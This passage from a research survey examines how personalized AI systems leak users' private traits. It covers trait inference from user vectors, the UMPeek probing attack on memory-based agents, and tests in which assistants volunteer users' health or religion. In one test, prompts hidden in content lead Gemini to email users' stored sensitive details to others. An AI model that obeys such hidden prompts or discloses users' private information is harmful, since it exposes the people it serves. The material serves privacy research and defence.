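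On a white-supremacist forum, the scores showed that authors aligned strongly with lists of slurs and drifted further right as they kept posting. P-RLHF also feeds its user embeddings to the language model as if they were words, so an attacker could compute the same score for them. That score may mean little, however, because *POLAR* deliberately pulls each author's vector towards the words the author uses, whereas P-RLHF trains the embedding only to predict choices between answers.

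Claims that preference vectors reveal groups of people need a comparison with chance. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) fitted a vector to each of 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They found pairs of people with similar vectors, divided everyone into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. Accuracy was 53.2% and 52.7% in the two clusters, compared with 52.1% for a single model.

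The most similar pair among 21 people had a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Chance could explain this, because 21 people form 210 pairs, and about one in 210 pairs of random eight-number vectors would be that similar. With 40 people and 16 numbers each, the highest similarity was 0.68, which is also about what chance would produce. The dataset has no trait labels, so even real clusters would not show that the vectors reveal anything sensitive.

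### What the conversations already give away

The operator of a chatbot also has the text of the conversations, and language models are good at guessing traits from text. In 2024, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer age, location and gender from ordinary online comments, even when the writers had stated none of them. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with public weights get about half of such attributes right when the writer takes no precautions. Safety training rarely stops these models from guessing, because the request looks harmless.

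Even one request to a chatbot can reveal personal attributes. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), an attacker that saw only a user's query correctly inferred 55% of the tested attributes. Given the user's full personal profile, which contains the answers, it inferred all of them.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) provides a baseline for the people in PRISM, whose preferences reward models are trained to predict. It gave every conversation to a language model, Kimi, asked it to guess the user's age band, gender, education, marital status, ethnicity, religion and whether English was their first language, and checked the guesses against the users' profiles. An attack on PRISM user vectors would have to improve on guesses like these to show that the vectors give the operator new information.

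A vector might add little to what someone's conversations already reveal. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the conversations have already raised the probability of a trait from 10% to 50%. The noisy weight of 2, which by itself raised the probability from 10% to 14%, would now raise it from 50% to 59%. This assumes the weight and the text are independent evidence. If the weight mostly reflects the topics of the conversations, it adds less.

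Kirk and colleagues suggest a related reason why pooled training did nearly as well as personal embeddings. People with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a model with no user vector can learn which answers suit which kind of question and get from the prompt some of the information the vector was meant to provide.

For a partner company or a thief without the conversations, leakage is everything the vector reveals beyond the population average or whatever else they already know about the person. Sending a partner the vectors instead of the conversations probably still exposes much less, but how much less is an open question.

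### An experiment that would answer the question

Developers of these systems have noticed the danger. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another way to fit a reward model to each user, warns that removing user identifiers may not stop the model from memorizing or revealing private information. A direct test is feasible with public data:

1. Train LoRe, RBD, P-RLHF and VPL on PRISM and Community Alignment, without giving them any demographic information.
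2. Train a classifier to predict each trait from the user vectors of some people, and test it on the others.
3. Train a second classifier on the same people's prompts, and a third on prompts and vectors together. The difference between these two is what the vector tells an operator who already has the text.
4. Refit the vectors after randomly swapping which answer each person preferred. Any accuracy that survives comes from the topics and answers in the record, since the choices no longer mean anything.
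5. Repeat the test with 5, 15, 50 and 225 comparisons per person, and with planted groups that differ much less than those of Eldagla and colleagues.

The Community Alignment dataset can also be used to check the role of topics. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, some of the dataset's preference pairs recur in different conversations. Vectors fitted only to pairs that many people judged could not reveal which topics each person had asked about.

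PRISM also includes a useful intermediate target for prediction. Before their conversations, participants rated the importance of eight qualities in an answer, such as factual accuracy, from 0 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) links these ratings to 29,347 scored answers from 1,396 participants. If the ratings cannot be predicted from a user vector, the vector is unlikely to reveal participants' religion through their preferences, though it might still do so through the topics they discussed.

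The cost would be modest. Eldagla and colleagues spent less than $15 on graphics processors for their whole project, and each fit on Community Alignment took about three minutes on an ordinary processor. P-RLHF and VPL would cost more because they also train a language model.

The number of people is a tighter limit. With the 1,029 PRISM users in the RBD experiment, and a rotation that tests each user once, the 95% margin of error on the AUC would be about 0.04 for a trait that divides people evenly and 0.06 for one held by 10%. That is precise enough to detect the AUC of 0.64 in the noisy Bayesian example. It could miss a leak as small as the 51-to-49 lean, which would produce an AUC of about 0.53 from 15 choices. A company with millions of users could still exploit that lean once each user had made a few hundred comparisons.

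## Can outsiders infer a user's traits from personalized answers?

Someone who only exchanges messages with a person's assistant sees just its answers. Lists of recommended films have revealed something about users' gender, and personalized answers could reveal more, because in the formula for the ideal policy, the probability of each answer depends directly on the user's reward.

### From answers back to weights

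Write r_u for the reward of user u and π_u for the ideal policy under that reward. Comparing two answers, a and b, to the same prompt removes the formula's constant:

log[π_u(a | x) / π_u(b | x)] − log[π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x)] = η · (r_u(x, a) − r_u(x, b))

The first term is the log-odds of a against b under the user's policy, and the second is the same quantity under the reference policy. Personalization therefore shifts the log-odds by exactly η times the user's reward difference.

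Now suppose the reward uses a shared basis with K directions, and let Δ be the vector of a's score minus b's score on each direction. The shift is then η · (Δ · w_u), which gives a linear equation in the user's K weights. K pairs of answers give K equations. If no pair's Δ is a linear combination of the others, the equations have a single solution, the user's K weights multiplied by η.

In an example with K = 2 and η = 1, the two directions happen to track detail and warmth. A user with weights (2, −1) likes detail and dislikes warmth.

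- In the first pair, Δ is (1, 0), so a has more detail and equal warmth. The shift is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2.
- In the second pair, Δ is (1, 1), so a has more of both. The shift is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1.

An attacker who measures these shifts can tell from the first shift that the weight on detail is 2. The second shift, 1, is the sum of the two weights, so the weight on warmth is 1 − 2 = −1. If the reference policy gives both answers in each pair equally often, the personalized policy gives answer a 88% of the time in the first pair and 73% in the second.

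An attacker who does not know η learns the weights only up to scale. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the weight of the drift penalty by the same positive number leaves the ideal policy unchanged. Weights of (4, −2) with an η of 0.5 would produce the same answers. Not knowing the scale hides little, since the attacker still learns that the user likes detail twice as strongly as they dislike warmth. In LoRe, the weights add up to one, so their ratios are enough to determine them.

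### What the calculation needs

The calculation uses the reference policy, the shared basis and the probabilities of the answers. An outsider normally has none of these, but can use a rough substitute for each.

A chat service doesn't show probabilities, but an attacker can estimate them by repeating a request and counting the answers. If the assistant chooses between the first pair of answers 100 times, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.3, compared with a true value of 2. Counting works only for short choices, such as which of two hotels to book, because long answers almost never recur word for word. The attacker also needs pairs whose answers differ in distinct ways. If the second Δ were (1, 0.1), an error of 0.1 in the second shift would change the estimated weight on warmth by 1.

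An attacker can use another account in place of the reference policy. Subtracting the log-odds under user v's policy from those under user u's cancels π₀ and leaves η · Δ · (w_u − w_v). If v is an empty account the attacker has just opened, the result shows how user u differs from a new user.

Without the shared basis, the attacker cannot tell what each direction means. But a list of shifts on a fixed set of pairs is itself a kind of user vector, so the usual trait classifier could work on it.

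Real policies follow the formula only loosely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as an approximate optimizer of the penalised reward, and a single network has to serve every prompt and user, so adjusting it for one affects its answers to others. A service that uses its reward model to pick the best of several drafts does not follow the formula, though its picks still depend on the reward. Even with a perfect calculation, the attacker recovers only the weights the model has learned for a user, which the results on PRISM and Community Alignment suggest are mostly noise.

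No published attack appears to solve these equations for a user-conditioned reward model. Several 2026 attacks infer private information from answers alone, but they target assistants that store facts about the user in memory and read them as part of the prompt.

### What a single reply gives away

In the simplest case, a hotel, an airline or a colleague reads one ordinary message from an assistant. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by giving assistants the memories of ten invented people. Each memory held 27 everyday statements and three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Muslim faith or financial distress. The assistant then handled a routine request, such as one about conference lodging. A second language model read only the assistant's message and made at most three guesses about the user's private traits.

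The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without considering the trait. They also ran every task without the three sensitive records and subtracted how often the guesser still named the trait.

| Model | Trait guessed, ordinary instructions | Trait guessed, instructions not to overshare | Trait stated outright, instructions not to overshare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 40.8% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
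| Sonnet-5.5 | 26.1% | 16.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 19.4% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.7% | 27.4% | 2.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 61.3% | 37.4% | 14.7% |

These figures count a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. A check for explicit statements alone would still pass the first three models almost every time.

Many of the clues came from help nobody had requested. An assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, or mention that its user has to be back before sundown on Friday. Huang and colleagues point out that the assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medical supplies.

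Removing the name of the trait from the memory records but keeping the other details barely changed GPT-6.1-Sol's leakage with a single guess, which went from 21.0% to 20.6%. A PLUS summary that lists someone's medical supplies could similarly leak their illness without ever naming it. More reasoning before each reply did not consistently reduce leakage either.

The ten traits may leak more than most because Huang and colleagues chose ones that affect everyday decisions about food, travel or money, whereas a political opinion, for example, would rarely affect which hotel someone books.

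A reply can also contain clues that a human reader would miss. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) tests whether an attacker can tell if an assistant has a particular memory, such as a pregnancy, in its context. The attacker queries the same public model with and without that memory, then trains a small language model to tell the two sets of replies apart. The attack requires only the text of the replies, not probabilities, and the attacker's own queries replace the reference policy and the shared basis.

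The attack on Claude Opus 4.6 detected 63.8% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 31.9% of those that were absent. The difference between these rates, called the advantage, was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked for explicit mentions. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, the attack found 14.0% of the memories and the language model found 8.2%.

Suppose an assistant's memory records a pregnancy for 50 of 1,000 users. At the stricter threshold, the attack would flag 7 of those 50 and about 23 other users. Fairoze and colleagues also tested only one person's memories, so it is unclear whether a classifier would work on someone whose memories are worded differently.

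### Testing guesses across several requests

One reply often has several possible explanations. An assistant that books a vegetarian restaurant may be following its user's diet, or the restaurant may simply be the best one nearby. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents UMPeek, an attack that uses further requests to tell such explanations apart. The attacker, someone the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a service provider, sends ordinary requests and never asks about the assistant's memory. They see only the replies and any visible actions.

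The attacker starts with a choice that the request left open. If nobody mentioned diet and the assistant chose vegetarian food, the attacker hypothesizes that the user is vegetarian. If the request specified vegetarian food, the choice is not evidence either way. The attacker then repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, and tries a different task, such as arranging catering, to see whether the hypothesis predicts a new choice. The attacker selects each request to resolve what is still uncertain, and keeps a hypothesis only if the assistant's behaviour supports it and never contradicts it.

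The main experiment used four benchmarks: PersonaMem-v2 (multiple-choice questions), PersonaLens (everyday tasks), ETAPP (tasks that need software tools) and LoCoMo (questions about long conversations). Three memory systems, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem with LangGraph, supplied stored information to the same language model. The experiment tested each system on 16,323 interactions, for a total of 48,969 evaluations. UMPeek and seven earlier attacks could each send up to 16 follow-up requests.

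Missed facts and wrong guesses both lower the recovery score, which is twice the number of correct claims, divided by the number of claims made plus the number of facts to find. If there are three facts to find and an attacker makes four claims, two of them correct, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. UMPeek averaged 0.619, and the best earlier attack averaged 0.100. UMPeek's claims also better predicted what the assistant would do in tasks the attacker had not seen, scoring 0.289 against 0.147.

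The gap between 0.619 and 0.100 is partly because several of the earlier attacks try to extract stored text or hidden prompts, which they can't reach in this set-up. Weakened versions of UMPeek are a better comparison. On a balanced subset where the full attack scored 0.651, a version with a fixed list of questions scored 0.281, although both sent about 15 follow-ups. A version that used only the assistant's first reply scored 0.003. Most of the information therefore came from a well-chosen series of requests, none of which needs to look suspicious.

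Li and colleagues also tested three commercial memory services: Google's Vertex AI Memory Bank, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Memory and the hosted version of Mem0. They gave each service synthetic conversation histories, and the service itself selected what to keep. With at most three requests per target, UMPeek scored 0.500 on average, and the best other attack scored 0.180. On Google's service, UMPeek's confidence interval overlapped those of the other attacks.

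The researchers chose only 20 targets per service, each because the service had retained the fact in question. The scores therefore measure how exposed a retained fact is, not how often a user's facts leak. These two measures can differ widely. OpenClaw, a personal agent that the researchers tested separately, retained only 28 of 206 facts, but its first reply gave away the retained fact in all 25 cases they then examined.

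The experiments have other limits. The user histories were largely synthetic, and a generated persona may show its preferences more clearly and consistently than a real person would. PersonaLens, for instance, combines demographic details from PRISM participants with generated preferences and past interactions. In the main experiment, scoring relied on word overlap, so a claim in the right category could count as correct if its words overlapped with the reference by at least 72%. This rule can reject a correct paraphrase or accept a long claim with one crucial word wrong. Li and colleagues also mostly give examples of ordinary tastes, such as an interest in travel photography, and do not report results for sensitive traits separately.

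The main limit of UMPeek as evidence about reward models is that its targets used stored memories, and none had a trained user-conditioned reward. Among methods that condition a reward model on the user, PLUS is the most similar to those targets, because a chatbot can read its written summary like a memory. UMPeek would probably work on PLUS with little change. It would probably find less in P-RLHF, VPL and LoRe, whose learned numbers may contain little information about a person's lasting tastes.

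### Defences and what they cost

The researchers tried three defences against UMPeek. PrivacyChecker checks whether the information in a reply suits the context before the assistant sends it. The Theory-of-Mind defence assesses how the person asking could use the reply. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares each choice with the one the assistant would make without personalization. It adds up the evidence over successive requests and withholds further choices once the total passes a threshold.

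UMPeek adapted its requests to what each defence let through. In the table, lower recovery means better privacy, and a higher task score means a more useful assistant. Each benchmark has its own task score, so task scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | PrivacyChecker: recovery | PrivacyChecker: task score | Theory-of-Mind: recovery | Theory-of-Mind: task score | Counterfactual: recovery | Counterfactual: task score |
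|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2 | 0.324 | 0.664 | 0.445 | 0.682 | 0.260 | 0.482 |
| PersonaLens | 0.503 | 0.273 | 0.631 | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| ETAPP | 0.421 | 0.118 | 0.454 | 0.390 | 0.280 | 0.356 |
| LoCoMo | 0.034 | 0.095 | 0.247 | 0.404 | 0.037 | 0.288 |

UMPeek's recovery, averaged over the benchmarks, was 0.444 under the Theory-of-Mind defence, 0.321 under PrivacyChecker and 0.187 under the counterfactual defence. After 16 follow-ups, it still recovered about 90%, 65% and a little under 40%, respectively, of what it recovered with no defence. A test that stopped at the first reply would have made the first two defences look much stronger. This supports Salha-Galvan and Xu's argument that privacy audits should follow whole series of interactions and let the tester adapt to earlier answers.

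The counterfactual defence leaks least on average because it tests for the evidence an attacker would use, which is a choice that would have been different without the personal information. In the formula for the ideal policy, that difference is the shift in log-odds, which also makes the answers suit the user. In the earlier example, halving the first shift from 2 to 1 would lower the share of preferred answers from 88% to 73%. Each choice would then give an attacker about a third as much evidence that the user differs from the default. A shift of zero would end the leak, but every user would then get the reference policy.

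Task scores were lower under the counterfactual defence than under the Theory-of-Mind defence on all four benchmarks. Li and colleagues also varied the threshold, but no setting both stopped the recovery of user traits and kept the assistant as useful as it was without a defence.

The comparison with PrivacyChecker is more mixed. On LoCoMo, PrivacyChecker leaked slightly less, but its task score was only a third as high. On ETAPP, it leaked more and had a lower task score. So a defence can make an assistant much less useful without protecting the user any better.

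The counterfactual defence was also tested on a smaller set of targets with one part removed at a time. Removing the running total raised recovery only slightly, from 0.179 to 0.190. Removing the comparison, so that the defence suppressed personal content whether or not that content had affected the choice, raised recovery to 0.242 and lowered the task score on every benchmark. On ETAPP, the claims that UMPeek recovered under the full defence predicted the assistant's later behaviour about as well as those it recovered under the two reduced versions.

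### What commercial assistants keep about their users

These attacks can recover only what an assistant has retained. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved, drawn from 65 of 80 people who had requested their data under EU law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without any explicit request that the researchers could detect.

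A language model labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the sensitive categories of GDPR Article 9, most often about health. Of the participants who had any memories, 54% had at least one sensitive memory, although OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT does not save sensitive information unless the user asks. About half of all memories described something psychological, usually a wish or a goal. The model agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time, so the shares of personal and sensitive data are approximate.

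A language model rated 77% of the memories as direct statements or paraphrases of what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. In one case, a request for bands like Nirvana became the memory that the user likes Nirvana. An attacker who recovered a memory like that would learn what the assistant recorded about the user, which may not be true.

The saved memories that Dash and colleagues counted may be only part of what an assistant can recall. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using free accounts and two invented people with 83 attributes each. They chose unusual values so that an assistant could not guess them from general knowledge. After ordinary conversations that never asked the assistant to remember anything, they deleted the chat history, kept the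 saved memory, and asked about each attribute.

ChatGPT had kept 81% of the attributes and Claude 31%, with the other assistants in between, counting everything that could be seen or elicited. Specific questions revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory pages where users can check what an assistant has stored. The pages for Gemini and Copilot showed none of the attributes. Users therefore cannot tell from these pages what an outsider might be able to infer.

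Deleting the chat history and saved memory did not always stop the assistants from disclosing the attribute. When the researchers asked again 48 hours after deleting both, ChatGPT still disclosed it in 27% of its answers to specific questions and Copilot in 24%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. These percentages are rough because the test used two invented people, but the differences between the assistants are large.

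Text from other people can also end up in Copilot's memory. When the invented users pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember", the share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%. The documents held the users' own details, and the users had asked only for help with the text.

Jarin and colleagues also checked whether stored information reached other people by email. They tested only Gemini, because the other assistants did not send emails on their own. They used the kind of prompts an attacker could hide in harmless-looking content, and counted an attribute as leaked if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation.

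Of the 83 attributes, 59 reached the recipient at least once, and the overall leakage rate was 31.9%. The emails stated outright a home address, emergency treatment after a miscarriage and a family's reaction to someone coming out as gay. Identifiers leaked at a rate of only about 10%, so whatever protected them did not also protect details about health or family life.

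## Can traits be removed, or data kept on the device, without losing personalization?

If a user vector contains no information about a trait, nothing computed from that vector alone can reveal the trait. Some researchers have therefore tried to train recommenders whose user vectors contain no information about gender or age. Others leave the vectors unchanged and keep the underlying data on the user's device, so that the operator has less to expose.

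### Training against an attacker

Resheff and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two models work against each other. A recommender learns the user vectors, and a small classifier tries to read gender and age from them. Training repeats three adjustments:

1. The classifier changes its own parameters to predict the traits better from the current vectors.
2. The recommender changes the vectors to predict better which films people watch.
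3. The recommender also moves each vector in the direction that makes the classifier's predictions worse.

The last two adjustments form a single update to a user's vector p:

p ← p − α · (gradient of the recommendation loss − λ · gradient of the trait loss)

A loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and its gradient is the direction in which it grows fastest. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to reduce errors, and α is the step size. The minus sign before λ reverses this for the traits, so the update increases the classifier's errors. λ sets how much weight privacy gets, and when it is zero, the system is an ordinary recommender.

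The table shows some of the results on MovieLens 1M. The last column is the share of users whose most recent film, held back from training, appeared among the system's ten recommendations.

| Numbers per vector | λ | Gender correct | Age bracket correct | Held-back film in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the largest group | – | 71.7% | 34.7% | – |
| 10 | 0 | 77.0% | 41.3% | 3.05% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 2.88% |
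| 10 | 1 | 71.7% | 34.5% | 2.43% |
| 50 | 0 | 77.8% | 44.9% | 2.65% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 72.2% | 34.6% | 2.22% |
| 50 | 1 | 86.0% | 70.3% | 2.22% |

With ten-number vectors and λ at 0.1, the defence brought the classifier down to the baseline and reduced recommendation accuracy by about 6%. With fifty-number vectors and λ at 1, it made the leak much worse. Resheff and colleagues suspect that the updates were too large and training became unstable.

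Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning*, trained a recommender against an attacker that also uses the list of films a person has rated or been recommended. On the smaller MovieLens 100K dataset, this lowered the attacker's AUC from 0.77 to 0.60 for gender and from 0.71 to 0.54 for age. The share of the 35 recommendations that matched films the user had actually rated fell only from 15.6% to 15.2%. BlurMe's invented ratings gave slightly weaker protection and cut that share to 11.8%.

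These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. The test attacker was trained on other users' unaltered histories, never on protected ones. The researchers also replaced 35 of each test user's real ratings with recommendations. When they replaced 40 or 45 instead, the AUC without the defence stayed exactly the same, which suggests that they measured it on intact histories. If so, part of the drop in AUC may come from the missing ratings.

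Adversarial training protects only the traits that the operator chooses to target. When Beigi and colleagues trained against a gender attacker alone, the AUC for predicting age was still 0.68. The operator also needs to know the targeted traits of the people it trains on. A company that wanted to hide its users' religion would first have to ask many of them about it, and the record of their answers would be more dangerous than the vectors.

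### Attackers trained after the defence

The main objection to adversarial training is that it defeats one classifier, and an attacker can train another on the finished vectors. According to Resheff and colleagues, Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that new classifiers could still recover demographic traits from vectors representing text, even though the classifier used in training failed.

Resheff and colleagues tried several other classifiers on their ten-number vectors, including decision trees and support vector machines, and none predicted gender correctly for more than 71.8% of users. However, they ran this check with λ at 1, where the defence reduced recommendation accuracy by a fifth, and not at 0.1, where the reduction was 6%. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure when 71.7% of users are men, because a classifier can predict "male" for everyone and still rank women slightly differently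 from men, which an AUC would reveal.

RAID, the defence of Feng and colleagues, tries to give the user vectors of every group, such as men and women, the same distribution, without using an opposing classifier. If the distributions were identical, no classifier could tell the groups apart. RAID first trains the recommender normally. It then computes a central distribution between the groups and adds a penalty for each group's distance from it. The distance is the total amount the vectors would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The central distribution must stay spread out, because squeezing all users together would remove information about their tastes as well as their gender.

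Feng and colleagues trained new attackers on the protected vectors, using the traits of 80% of users. On MovieLens 1M, RAID reduced the attackers' balanced accuracy from 70–75% to 50% for gender and from 57–62% to 33–38% for age, at or close to chance. On average across four datasets and three recommenders, RAID lowered the hit rate (how often the held-back item appears among the recommendations) by 6.4%, while adversarial training lowered it by 14.7%.

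Results were weaker on Last.fm-360K, a music dataset with 130,000 listeners. With one recommender, the attacker could still identify gender with 64% balanced accuracy, down from 73%, and two recommenders still leaked age. Adversarial training did far worse there, raising the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender on one recommender from 72% to 98%. The instability that Resheff and colleagues saw therefore also occurs outside their set-up.

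For MovieLens 1M, Feng and colleagues also tried twelve different attackers. The best of them reached these balanced accuracies:

| Defence | Gender | Age (three groups) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 64% | 71% |
| RAID | 53% | 33% |

One of the twelve attackers in this table, a support vector machine, scored only 41% for gender against RAID, which otherwise looks close to perfect. Feng and colleagues count a lower score as better protection, but as with BlurMe, an attacker can reverse every answer and score 59% here. The low score may arise because RAID matches the groups across all users at once. If the women among the 80% with known gender lie slightly to one side of the men, the women among the remaining 20% must lie slightly to the other side for the totals to match. A classifier trained on the first set would then be wrong about the second more often than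 right.

### Does a small leak mean an easy fix?

Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, found that weakly encoded traits were no easier to remove than strongly encoded ones in behavioural biometric systems, which recognise people by their voice, gaze, typing or walk. These systems also turn each person into a vector. The researchers measured gender leakage from 11 models on nine datasets and applied four removal methods to the finished vectors. They measured usefulness by the equal error rate, the error rate when a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the real user.

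Voice leaked the most, and its leakage was the easiest to remove. For one voice model, a removal method cut the accuracy of gender guesses from 86.1% to 52.1%, while the error rate rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. The typing model Type2Branch leaked much less, with 62.7% of guesses correct, but the most effective method lowered that only to 59.3%, and the error rate rose from 8% to 27%.

Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the vector encodes the trait. A method can delete gender and leave identity intact if gender has its own directions in the vector, but if the two share directions, deleting one damages the other. This is plausible, but they infer it from how well removal worked and did not measure the directions separately. They also describe typing vectors as generally resistant to removal, but their results are mixed. For BehaveFormer, another typing model tested on the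 same dataset, one method lowered the accuracy of gender guesses from 62% to 50%, while the error rate rose by less than a point.

If reward models behave the same way, an audit that finds only slight leakage of religion from user vectors would not show that the operator could easily remove that information. The operator would have to try removing it, then attack the altered vectors to see whether religion can still be inferred. In one eye-tracking test, a removal method raised the accuracy of gender guesses from 57% to 79%.

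### What removal costs when a trait shapes preferences

Better methods can't eliminate every trade-off between privacy and personalization. Suppose users are split evenly between groups A and B. In group A, 80% prefer warm answers and 20% prefer brief ones, and in group B the shares are reversed. If the user vector records each person's preference, the system can choose the right style every time, but an attacker can use the same vector to guess the group correctly for 80% of users, by answering "A" for everyone who prefers warmth and "B" for everyone else.

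To hide the group, the system must record "warm" in the vector equally often for both groups, for example for 50 out of every 100 people. That means recording "brief" for 30 of the 80 people in group A who like warmth, and "warm" for 30 of the 80 in group B who like brevity. The attacker's accuracy then falls by 30 points, from 80% to 50%, and the share of users who get the right style falls by the same amount, from 100% to 70%.

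For two groups of equal size, where p_A and p_B are the shares that like warmth, the general rule is:

attacker's accuracy before removal = 0.5 + |p_A − p_B| / 2

best possible share of correct styles after removal = 1 − |p_A − p_B| / 2

If the shares are 55% and 45%, complete removal lowers accuracy by 5 points. If the trait fully determines the preference, the system can do no better than chance after removal. If the groups have the same preferences, removal doesn't lower accuracy. The rule applies when the system picks the style from the vector alone.

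When the groups differ in size, the smaller one can suffer almost all of the loss in accuracy. If group A makes up 90% of users, the solution that lowers average accuracy least is to leave its records alone and record "warm" for 80% of group B as well. Group A still gets the right style every time, but group B gets it only 40% of the time. The average is 94%, so a 60-point loss for the minority lowers the overall rate by only 6 points. RAID tends to have a similar effect, because it deliberately moves small groups further than large ones to preserve overall accuracy. Average hit rates like those above would not reveal this difference between groups.

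The small drop in performance on MovieLens suggests that gender accounts for only a small part of people's film choices. Religion may matter more to which answers people prefer about marriage or diet. Prompts to a chatbot could also reveal the trait even after the operator has removed it from the vector.

### Training without collecting the comparisons

Federated learning leaves people's comparisons on their own devices. A server sends the current model to a few devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns the changed parameters, and the server averages these into a new shared model. When papers call this "privacy-preserving", they often mean only that the raw data stay on the device. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense for FedVPA-GP, a federated version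 of variational preference learning (VPL).

A single device has few comparisons, so VPL's encoder tends to collapse and give everyone the same vector. FedVPA-GP prevents this in two ways. It replaces VPL's fixed starting distribution with a mixture of other users' vector distributions, and it pushes vectors toward a few widely separated reference points. In the tests, half the devices held only comparisons about helpfulness, and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the trained policy's answers against those of the untrained model. With 100 devices and the language model Gemma-2B, the win rates were:

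| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy (federated DPO) | 41% | 75% |
| VPL with plain federated training | 53% | 80% |
| FedVPA-GP | 60% | 92% |

The percentages are rough because each evaluation used at most 30 answers. Koo and colleagues do not compare FedVPA-GP with the same method trained on pooled data, so it is unknown how much performance, if any, is lost by keeping the data local.

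The privacy gain is smaller than it sounds, because the server still collects vectors that describe users. In every round, each participating device sends the server its average user vector of 32 numbers, along with 32 more for the spread. The server forwards these to the devices in the next round and groups users by their vectors. After training, it uses the stored vectors to train the policy. The server, and other users' devices, therefore have the input for a trait classifier. The server also has the reward model that takes the vectors as input, so it can predict which of two answers about, say, abortion a particular user would probably prefer, without asking them. Koo and colleagues report no attack and add no noise.

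In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) propose FedGD, a method that sends less to the server. It trains one shared reward model, which each device then adapts to its owner without sending anything back. The server never receives a user vector or a finished personal model.

Keeping data local did not reduce accuracy for either federated method in one test, in which 34 people had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Each method's model received a final round of training on the individual's own comparisons. With Gemma-2B, FedGD then predicted 72.4% of new choices, compared with 71.5% for ordinary federated training, 66.4% for a model first trained on everyone's pooled data, and 67.7% for a model trained only on the individual's data. The test covered 1,700 choices, too few to separate the two federated methods. Kim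 and colleagues suggest that averaging cancels out people's opposing preferences, so the shared model learns to detect a difference, such as simple versus technical wording, without favoring either. A few training steps can then make it favor one or the other.

This works poorly when one group outnumbers the others, because the shared model then fits the majority's preferences. FedGD corrects for this by sampling the groups equally, so the server must identify each user's group. The server keeps several reward models, and each device selects the one that best predicts its owner's choices. In a simulation with 40 users in four groups of unequal size, the server recovered all four groups exactly. This was an easy case because the groups differed only in taste, and taste decided every choice. If tastes divided along religious lines, the same procedure would sort users by religion. The main experiments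 measure accuracy and ease of adaptation, not leakage.

The parameters that devices return can also reveal preferences. Take a simple reward model that multiplies an answer's features by weights. Training it on one preference pair changes the weights by

α · (1 − P) · Δ

Here α is the step size, P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, and Δ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. Suppose the preferred answer scored 2 points higher on detail and 1 point lower on warmth. With α at 0.1 and P at 0.5, the weight on detail rises by 0.1 and the weight on warmth falls by 0.05. Anyone who sees that update knows what the person chose. A real device returns the combined effect of many pairs (in FedGD, 30 steps of 16 pairs each). Combining pairs makes the individual comparisons harder to recover, but the total still summarizes the person's taste fairly well,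 much as a user vector does.

Cryptographic protocols can let a server see only the sum of many devices' updates. Neither method could use such a protocol without changes, because FedVPA-GP's server needs each user's vector and FedGD's server needs to know each user's group. Adding noise to the updates, which the next section covers, would limit what they reveal.

### Profiles that stay on the device

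A service can also keep the profile on the device while a powerful model on the server writes most of the answer. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* presents such a system, called P³:

1. The server's model sees only the question and drafts the next few tokens.
2. A small model on the device, which can read the profile, compares the probability it gives each drafted token with that of its own favourite.
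3. If the ratio is too low, the device rejects the token and substitutes one of its own.
4. The server continues from the corrected text.

Suppose the server suggests "steak" to a user whose profile mentions being vegetarian. The device's model gives "steak" a probability of 0.02 and its most probable word, "tofu", 0.5. The ratio is 0.04, so with a threshold of 0.1 the device replaces the word. If a replacement would contain personal identifiers or words the user has listed as private, the server receives a placeholder instead.

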